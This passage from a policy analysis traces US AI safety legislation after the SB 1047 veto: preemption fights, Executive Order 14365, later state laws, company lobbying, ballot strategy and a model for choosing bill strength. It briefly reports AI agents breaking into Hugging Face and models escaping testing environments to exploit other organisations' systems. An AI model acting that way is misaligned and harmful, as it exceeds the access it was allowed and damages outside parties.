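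The vote makes the opposition look more united than it was a few days earlier, because many senators joined once the moratorium had clearly failed. Republicans controlled the Senate, so the moratorium's fate depended on them. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had come out against it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The conservative activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for big technology companies. Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill’s ban* reports that he also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral.

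Groups that had worked on SB 1047 also opposed the moratorium. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, led a coalition of more than 140 organisations together with Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance (Encode AI, 2025). Economic Security Project Action, the national affiliate of another sponsor, signed a letter to the Senate from The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safety laws, helped organise 260 state legislators against the moratorium. The legislators' letter, *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, had 130 Republican and 129 Democratic signatures.

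This is decent evidence that the fight over SB 1047 built political capital for AI safety advocates, since Encode was able to help lead a national campaign after its defeat in California. It is weaker evidence that the campaign needed Encode, because the governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers and Bannon's audience already disliked technology companies.

The coalition was also defending laws that others had championed. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led a letter from members of the state's House delegation. *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025) lists examples that include performers' rights over digital copies of themselves, discrimination in hiring, and chatbots that offer mental health care. None of the examples concerns catastrophic risk, because no state yet had a law on it. Wiener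 added the main safety duties to SB 53 only after the Senate vote. If the moratorium had passed, California could not have enforced them.

### The defence bill and Executive Order 14365

Supporters of preemption tried again within months. StateScoop reported that a House subcommittee held a hearing called "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" In November 2025 Trump asked Congress to put a single federal standard into the annual defence bill or pass it separately, and warned that China would otherwise catch up.

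His staff had meanwhile drafted an executive order, dated 19 November, that criticized SB 53 by name. Transformer's *Here’s the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes the draft as calling the law "complex and burdensome" and based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. The draft also blamed such laws on people with a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning that they stirred up fear to get rules that suited them. This is the clearest sign that the push for preemption had become partly a reaction to AI safety advocates. Transformer also notes that one of the draft's legal arguments closely resembled one that Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. The firm, which had led the campaign against SB 1047, argued that the Constitution stops states from placing excessive burdens on interstate commerce even where Congress has passed no law.

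Many opponents of the moratorium also opposed the new attempt. The Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas spoke out against it. The Office of Sen. Markey publicly urged Senate Democrats to vote against the defence bill if it contained preemption. On 26 November Matsui (2025) sent another letter, this time citing Newsom's signing message for SB 53, so opponents of preemption were now defending AI safety law too. Republicans dropped the provision from the defence bill in December, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had helped organise the summer campaign, celebrated the result.

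Trump then issued the order. White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Executive Order 14365, is dated 11 December. It contains these instructions:

- The Attorney General must create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with such laws lose access to some federal broadband money that is not for building networks.
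- Other federal agencies must consider withholding grants from states that pass such laws, unless the states agree not to enforce them.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its own ban on deceptive practices overrides a state law.
- Trump's advisers must propose a federal law that overrides conflicting state laws but spares those on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI.

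The exemptions apply only to the proposed federal law. The order does not forbid the task force from suing over a child-safety law, although such a suit would be unpopular.

The final order no longer mentioned SB 53. The only state it named was Colorado (DLA Piper, 2025), whose law on algorithmic discrimination Trump accused of forcing models to give false answers. Colorado may have been an easier target. A complaint about "ideological bias" appeals to Trump's supporters, while Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and other large developers had accepted it.

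SB 53 was still at risk. The order directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that may violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information, and SB 53 is mostly about disclosure. Wiener had moved towards disclosure partly because the industry objected less to it than to bans and liability. That made the bill easier to sign, but it may also have left the law more open to challenge as compelled speech.

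### What the order achieved

An executive order gives instructions to federal officials and cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued from the start that Trump had no authority to ban state AI regulation. By late November 2026, the task force had not obtained a court ruling settling the question, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

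The administration's pressure still had some effect, most clearly in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced a bill much like SB 53, with the same thresholds and deadline for reporting incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

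Fiefia still won his primary in June, beating a sitting Republican senator by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, and he plans to bring the bill back. His case shows that the administration could stop an AI safety bill in a Republican-controlled state. The administration had less influence over Democrats. Hochul signed the RAISE Act despite Trump's order, and Illinois passed its audit bill the following spring.

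The reason for Colorado's retreat is less clear. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over its AI law, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker version before any court had ruled. The suits may have frightened legislators into weakening the law, but the state had already delayed it in 2025.

In July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal rules. Butler's group replied that the commission had no power to override state laws. The theory is aimed at laws that make models change their answers, so it would be hard to apply to SB 53, which makes developers publish their safety plans.

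### The bills of 2026

Only Congress could settle the matter quickly. On 20 March, the White House published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026) reports that Wiener, who was by then running for Congress, had called Republican attempts at preemption "ham handed" in a speech in Washington the month before. He still thought states should be free to act while Congress did nothing.

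Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, but unlike the moratorium, it offered something in return, including its twice-yearly audits. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that labour unions and consumer groups also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote that companies would use the freeze in court to get other state laws struck down.

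The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models using more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep their rules for companies that use AI, their protections for minors and their general laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's article on Butler's group.

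The narrower bill is less threatening to most of the coalition that beat the moratorium, but more threatening to AI safety advocates. The three areas it covers are the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. The word "new" might spare laws already in force, but states still couldn't strengthen them. Child-safety groups and attorneys general would keep most of what they fought for in 2025 and have less reason to fight again.

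Some allies seem willing to accept this trade. On 22 November, the bipartisan National Governors Association said that the federal government should oversee risks of national and international scope, while states should govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Under that division, the federal government would oversee most catastrophic risks from frontier models. Even Fiefia wants it to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, though he told a panel on 1 December that he opposes a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

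The November elections improved the advocates' position. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the bill's preemption clause into a floor, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

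The bill's full text had not appeared by the end of November. Trahan's version will be hard to pass, because Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 they need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. To win Republican votes, she will probably have to accept some preemption of state laws.

The advocates have more allies in Congress than in October 2024, shortly after nine California Democrats there publicly opposed SB 1047. A new AI safety caucus has more than two dozen members from both parties, and one of its leaders, George Whitesides, is a California Democrat. Wiener joins the House in January.

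### What the companies want

The companies' public position on federal law also changed during 2026. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, Reuters reported. On 29 September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord with Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. SB 1047 would have made the auditor compulsory. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it cannot override state law.

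On one reading, state laws pushed the companies towards federal rules. A developer that already has to satisfy California, New York and Illinois loses little from a similar national law, and would have only one set of forms to fill in. The terms proposed in Congress fit this account. In 2025 the industry sought preemption with no federal duties, but a year later the leading House proposal paired it with audits. Companies have reason to make concessions for preemption only if there are state laws to preempt, so the three states' laws gave the advocates something to trade.

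The more cynical reading is that companies want a weak federal rule to replace the state ones. OpenAI's call is less of a change than it seems, because the company also asked for federal regulation in 2024. It gave this as a reason to reject SB 1047, when no comparable federal bill was close to passing. Microsoft and Meta prioritised the moratorium when it contained no safety rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants a national standard, but it was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act, even though the bill still blocked new state duties at the time.

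The cynical reading seems right about the trade groups, which have opposed nearly every proposed compulsory audit. It fits Anthropic badly, since the company asked in June for mandatory testing and for government power to block a release. OpenAI is somewhere in between. It supported the Illinois audit and asked California to strengthen SB 53, but it made that request only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. That incident, rather than state laws, could also explain its September call.

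The companies' response to Trahan's floor won't show whether they sincerely want uniform rules. Even a company that does has a reason to oppose a floor, because New York could still go further than Congress. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade association, told the December panel that preemption "for its own sake" was not the aim and that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. It would be more revealing to ask the companies how strict a uniform law they would accept, and whether they would support one with compulsory audits and a duty to report incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

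## When to push a high-profile bill

On 18 November 2026, Newsom proposed stricter rules for AI developers than the ones he had vetoed in 2024. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), he wants the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. In an emergency, the state could order a model shut down immediately, whereas SB 1047 had only required developers to be able to shut down their own copies. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

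These recommendations are not yet a bill, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Whoever takes them to the legislature will have to decide whether to propose them all at once or start with some, much as Wiener had to in 2024.

### The cases side by side

The table includes the federal moratorium because it was the technology industry's own high-profile demand. It also includes SB 1119, a California law on companion chatbots, which people talk to like a friend. The law requires independent child-safety audits and yearly risk assessments, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). The entries for public attention are rough judgements.

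| Case | Size of the demand | Executive's prior position | Leading developers | Public attention | Recent incidents | Outcome | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Large | Newsom feared a "chilling effect" | xAI for, Anthropic cautiously for; OpenAI, Meta and Google against | Very high | None of note | Vetoed | Expert report, then SB 53 |
| Federal moratorium, 2025 | Very large: ten years, with no federal rules in return | Trump's advisers in favour | Meta and Microsoft for | High by the end | None of note | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Executive order, then narrower bills |
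| SB 53, 2025 | Modest | Newsom had welcomed his experts' report | Anthropic for; OpenAI wanted it loosened | Lower than in 2024 | Worrying test results | Signed | Similar laws elsewhere; proposals to strengthen it |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Large, then cut after passage | Hochul wanted SB 53's text | Heavy industry lobbying against | Moderate | Worrying test results | Signed after a rewrite | Campaign against Bores; Illinois reused the audit clause |
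| Utah HB 286, 2026 | Modest | White House "categorically opposed" | Unclear | Low | None of note | Died in the state Senate | Its author won a Senate seat and will try again |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Modest, plus a compulsory audit | No known objection | OpenAI and Anthropic for | Moderate | Signed before the Hugging Face break-in | Signed | Audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, 2026 | Small: a voluntary scheme | Newsom's experts had recommended outside checks | OpenAI and Anthropic not among SB 813's supporters in July | Moderate | Hugging Face break-in | Signed | Proposals for compulsory oversight |
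| California SB 1119, 2026 | Large for its subject: compulsory audits | Newsom vetoed a similar bill in 2025 | OpenAI had backed audits in a ballot measure | High | Lawsuit over a teenager's suicide | Signed | Too early to tell |

All the successful bills had a governor willing to sign the final text, but the sponsors secured this agreement at different times. Newsom thanked the experts for their "important report" three months before SB 53 reached him (Governor of California, 2025), so Wiener had a good idea of what Newsom would accept. Hochul agreed to the RAISE Act only after the legislature had passed it, which was still early enough in New York. Wiener never had Newsom's agreement on SB 1047.

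Governor Pritzker was an easier case. At the signing, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar laws but that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

Developer support helped, but some laws passed without it. The RAISE Act became law despite heavy lobbying. In 2026, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law that the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked him to veto, according to Broadband Breakfast.

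SB 53 asked for less than SB 1047 and won more votes. The Assembly passed it 57 to 7, the San Francisco Public Press reports, compared with 48 to 16 for SB 1047. But SB 1047 also had enough votes to pass, and Utah's bill failed even though it was about as modest as SB 53. The White House stopped the Utah bill, despite having no formal role in the state's legislature.

Public attention is a poor predictor of a bill's success. SB 1047 had more of it than any other state bill in the table, and it was vetoed. The laws of 2025 also did not need a dramatic incident to pass.

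The table covers only a few cases, and they are far from independent. Illinois copied California, and many of the same people worked on several of the bills. The table can therefore rule out some simple theories, but it can't establish what makes a bill succeed.

### Testing the advice of 2024

Dean Ball argued for splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills, partly because a bill with one subject would have forced people to discuss it. He observed in Hyperdimensional that only the liability provision had received much public debate, while identity checks for data-centre customers had received hardly any.

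Wiener followed the advice at first. SB 53 began mainly as a whistleblower bill, and some safety advocates were disappointed that it had no reporting or auditing requirements, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). But the bill grew, and the law that passed again combined several measures. SB 813 and AB 1405 are closer to what Ball had in mind, since both deal almost entirely with auditors. These narrower bills became law, but in a weaker form, as a voluntary scheme.

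Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast linked to the effective altruism movement, asked Ball whether people worried about extinction should join "a popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill" that also dealt with the concerns of unions, actors and others. Ball also warned advocates against an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation. He thought the AI safety movement was mostly optimistic about technology and would lose something valuable if it became another anti-technology cause.

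Advocates accepted union support without writing an omnibus bill. The California Federation of Labor Unions backed SB 53 and got a separate AI law, SB 947, which stops employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026 over the California Chamber of Commerce's objections.

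Keeping the bills separate was probably wise. Anthropic could endorse SB 53 without taking a position on how employers should dismiss people, and opponents of one bill had no reason to fight the other. Broad AI bills can pass, as Connecticut's did, but Colorado's did not last. The campaign against the federal moratorium is the best evidence for a broad coalition, but its members did not have to agree on new rules, as they would have for an omnibus bill.

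Ball's fear of a general anti-AI mood has partly come true without the advocates' help. In an exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates in November 2026. This concern helps anyone proposing an AI law, but a legislator can also satisfy those voters by blocking a data centre, which does nothing about biological weapons.

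Supporters of SB 1047 had also claimed that the fight proved they were independent of the technology companies, and so made alliances on the left possible. The labour federation's support for SB 53 fits this claim. But the San Francisco Public Press reports that Anthropic gave technical help with SB 53. That help and the company's later donations make the advocates look less independent. If they need developers' expertise and money, they can't rely for long on the reputation for independence they won in 2024.

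Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, Kohler and Klaus drew four lessons from the veto. They wanted both sides to be clearer about the trade-off between innovation and safety. They also wanted later bills to keep SB 1047's "trust but verify" approach, which combined freedom for developers with mandatory transparency and diligence. They pointed out that developers already had a duty of reasonable care under existing law, so the debate should turn to what that duty requires. They also recommended third-party audits.

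The second lesson has had the most effect. SB 53 requires the transparency they wanted, and the governor's experts used the phrase "trust but verify." One of those experts was the president of the Carnegie Endowment, so their agreement isn't quite independent. SB 53 did little with the third lesson, because it sets no standard of care and leaves the courts to work one out. Audits failed in SB 53 but returned in Illinois, and Newsom now recommends them. The first lesson has had the least effect. Most opponents still don't say how much danger they would accept, and most supporters don't say how much they would slow AI development.

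The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, viewed the veto more favorably. In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, Bailey (2024) thought it could lead to more pragmatic policy based on research, transparency and consensus. He also wanted AI companies to educate policymakers instead of only lobbying in reaction to bills.

Much of this happened. Newsom commissioned an expert report, and the next law was about transparency. Two years later, Bailey called compulsory transparency "the right starting point" in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He had also written that talk of catastrophe was giving way to a more measured discussion, but Newsom now warns of catastrophic events in his press releases. The industry became more proactive, though its best-known effort was a super PAC network. Bailey also leaves out the bill's role in bringing about the expert report.

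### The argument for a ballot measure

Some supporters of SB 1047 wanted to put the question to voters, because a governor cannot veto a ballot measure and the bill had polled well. But a ballot campaign can attract heavy corporate spending. Uber, Lyft and other gig-work companies spent $200 million on a successful measure in 2020, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026). That is several times what Leading the Future spent on the whole 2026 election. Support for SB 1047 was also shallow enough to collapse when a poll's wording favoured the opponents.

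After Newsom vetoed its chatbot safety bill in 2025, the children's group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure with similar provisions. OpenAI responded in December with a milder measure that mostly repeated existing law. In January 2026 the two merged their proposals. Common Sense dropped its proposed bans on smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of sexual conversation, but the joint measure kept independent audits.

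Eight months later Newsom signed SB 1119, which also requires audits. He had approved the voluntary scheme for other AI auditors the day before. The threat of a public vote may have made OpenAI more willing to compromise, and a company that has publicly accepted audits will find it awkward to oppose them in the legislature. But parents' lawsuits and anger about harm to children could also explain the new law.

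In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) assessed a proposed ballot measure to create a California AI Safety Commission, an independent state body with authority to regulate frontier AI companies. Frontier AI would be a riskier subject for a ballot than child safety, because most voters understand how a chatbot might harm a child but few can judge a compute threshold. Steve Padilla, the state senator behind an earlier chatbot law, objected that the merged measure would write its rules into the state constitution. Making rules for frontier models that hard to amend would be a serious mistake, because they need frequent changes.

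An initiative needed at least 546,651 signatures, so the threat of one is believable only from a group that can pay to collect them. Safety advocates now have donors who could fund this. They would probably get more from filing a measure and bargaining over it than from campaigning all the way to a vote.

### A simple model of the choice

A rough calculation helps to separate the disagreements. Suppose advocates can begin with a strong bill or a modest one. The expected value of each choice is

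$$V_{\text{strong}} = qS + (1-q)\,d\,r\,W$$

$$V_{\text{modest}} = mW + d\,m\,u\,(S-W)$$

where:

- $S$ and $W$ are the values of a strong and a weak law;
- $q$ and $m$ are the chances of passing the strong and the modest bill now;
- $r$ is the chance of getting a weak law after a veto of the strong bill;
- $u$ is the chance that legislators later strengthen a weak law;
- $d$ is the discount for delay, with 1 meaning that a later law is as good as an early one and 0 that it is worthless.

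The numbers below are illustrative. Let $S=10$, $W=3$, $m=0.6$, $u=0.3$ and $d=0.8$. The modest bill is worth $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ from the chance of a weak law now, plus about 1.0 from the chance of a stronger one later, for a total of about 2.8.

If $r=0.7$, advocates can still expect $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 3 = 1.68$ after a veto of the strong bill. The strong bill is therefore worth $1.68 + 8.32q$, which exceeds 2.8 once $q$ is above about 14 per cent. If $r=0.2$, a veto mostly ruins the chances of any law, and the threshold rises to about 24 per cent.

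The spending and building readings disagree about how $r$, the chance that a modest bill passes after a veto, compares with $m$, its chance without the fight. On the building reading, $r$ is higher than $m$, as with $r=0.7$ and $m=0.6$. On the spending reading, $r$ is well below $m$.

Three examples from Newsom's record give only a rough idea of $r$. Two of the bills he vetoed, SB 1047 and the 2025 chatbot bill, led to laws within about a year, but he vetoed the bill on self-driving trucks twice. A veto is often not final, but $r$ is clearly not 1.

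The value of $q$ in 2024 is harder to estimate. The lower of the Polymarket odds of a signature that September was 20 per cent, which is above 14 per cent but below 24. But by then the bill had already passed both houses. When Wiener introduced it in February, it still had to pass them, so the relevant chance was probably lower.

A sponsor should not assume that $m$ is high either. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 (about 12 per cent) became law. A modest bill with an experienced author and no determined opponent has a much better chance than the average bill, but Utah's also looked safe until the White House wrote its letter opposing it.

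The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from $r=0.7$ and $d=0.8$ except where stated.

| Change | Strong bill wins if $q$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| A veto leaves little chance of a later law ($r=0.2$) | 24% |
| Delay is more costly ($d=0.4$) | 16% |
| The modest bill is nearly certain to pass ($m=0.9$) | 30% |
| Legislators are more likely to strengthen a weak law ($u=0.6$) | 26% |
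| Fighting for the strong bill provokes lasting opposition that costs 1 point | 26% |
| A strong law has a 30% chance of later being cut back to a weak one | 17% |
| Advocates can try again if the modest bill fails, with the same chance as after a veto | 22% |

The last three rows add factors that the basic model omits. Of these, lasting opposition matters most, and its effect is also the hardest to estimate. The super PACs might have appeared without SB 1047, in which case the bill should be blamed for only part of the damage they do. Colorado is the reason to include a possible retreat. Broadband Breakfast reports that, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the replacement for the state's 2024 law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

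The chance to try again matters because politicians often reintroduce failed bills, as Doug Fiefia plans to do in Utah. The basic model allows a second attempt after a veto but treats the failure of a modest bill as final, which biases it against the modest strategy.

The calculation also understates the case for the strong bill, because it omits the possibility that legislators will strengthen a weak law passed after a veto, as they can any other law. Newsom now proposes to do that to SB 53. Correcting this alone would lower the threshold to about 3 per cent. Making both corrections gives about 17 per cent, close to the original figure.

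The model does not account for what other legislatures learn from a bill. An audit clause that failed in New York became law in Illinois, so a strong bill can be useful even if it fails in its own state. The model also treats a bill as either strong or modest, although SB 1047 became weaker as it moved through the legislature.

The thresholds mostly fall between 14 and 30 per cent. An ambitious bill can be worth trying even if it is unlikely to pass, but one with a 5 per cent chance is hard to justify unless its sponsors have good reason to expect some benefit after the defeat.

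### Acting early or waiting for an incident

Many AI safety advocates expect very powerful AI within a few years. In the model this means a low $d$, because a law that arrives after the dangerous systems is worth little. A low $d$ barely affects which bill to choose. With $d=0$, where only the first bill counts, the strong bill is the better choice if $q$ exceeds 18 per cent, which is between the two original thresholds. Urgency is a reason to introduce a bill now, but the best choice of bill still depends on what can pass.

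Bommasani and colleagues, the governor's experts, made a cautious case for haste. They wrote that policy windows "do not remain open indefinitely". They were unsure whether those who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but thought that if they are, doing nothing now would be extremely harmful.

The argument for waiting is that politicians respond to events, and Newsom's change of position supports it. His office presented the November recommendations as a response to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in other organisations' systems. Four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, he was asking for more than advocates had persuaded him to support in two years.

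The same illustrative numbers give an estimate of when waiting is better. Suppose a strong bill has a 15 per cent chance now and would have a 50 per cent chance after an incident. With $d=0.8$, waiting is better if a useful incident is at least 25 per cent likely in the meantime. With $d=0.4$, waiting is never better, even if the incident is certain.

The incidents of 2026 were useful warnings because they alarmed people without killing anyone. Advocates who wait for a warning are betting that the first serious accident will be about that size, but with catastrophic risks it might be larger. A large disaster would bring attention too late for its victims, and legislators may write bad laws in a panic.

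Advocates can also pass what is possible now and ask for more after an incident, which is roughly what happened in California. When the break-in happened, the state already had legal definitions, an office that receives incident reports, and a law that OpenAI could ask it to amend, which probably made it easier to respond quickly. But a weak law is less useful if it doesn't bring incidents to light, and SB 53 did not require this one to be reported. For advocates who plan to use incidents this way, a broad reporting duty is more useful than most other provisions of a modest law because it produces evidence for the next request.

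Advocates may not have much time to use the attention. Walters (2026), in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*, notes that the politicians who want tougher AI rules also depend on the proceeds of AI stocks to support the state budget. Newsom's successor will inherit both this conflict of interest and Newsom's recommendations.

### The governor, the fallback and the first demand

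Wiener's clearest mistake in 2024 was to send Newsom a bill without knowing what the governor would sign. Wiener may not have been entirely at fault, since he said the governor's staff would not engage. But an author who can't get a list of conditions from the governor's office by the summer should assume that a veto is likely and plan for one.

Supporters can make a bill harder for a governor to reject. Wiener built SB 53 around the report of Newsom's own experts, and the legislator who writes the next bill can quote Newsom's recommendations, though only his successor can sign it. Those recommendations include a promise of standards for "all" AI companies, which addresses Newsom's complaint in 2024 that SB 1047 ignored small models. The drawback of an early agreement is that the governor helps to write the bill.

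A fallback is a narrower bill that the author has ready in case the first one fails. Wiener introduced SB 53 only 100 days after the veto, and the delay would have been longer if he had needed to find new sponsors and draft everything from scratch. In the model, a good fallback raises $r$, which makes the strong bill less risky.

It's better not to advertise a weaker fallback text, however. A governor who knows one is available has less reason to sign the stronger bill, as the RAISE Act's sponsors found when Hochul offered them the text of SB 53 instead.

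Some campaigners open with a large demand so that a smaller one looks moderate. SB 1047 seems to have had this effect on Anthropic, which praised SB 53 by contrasting it with the earlier bill.

But the advocates had not planned SB 1047 as a large demand that would make later ones look moderate. They had called it "light-touch", and Ball, who thought the bill was sweeping, mocked them for it. A large demand can only make a later one look moderate if its supporters admit that it is large. If they present it as the bare minimum, its defeat suggests that even the minimum is too much, as Leicht feared.

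Advocates who ask for more than they want also lose trust. Anthropic became more favorable to the bill in August 2024 because it had stated its conditions and Wiener met most of them. Such bargains depend on each side believing what the other says it needs. Advocates can avoid this problem by asking for what they think is necessary, which for most of them goes well beyond SB 1047, and saying publicly which parts they would accept first.
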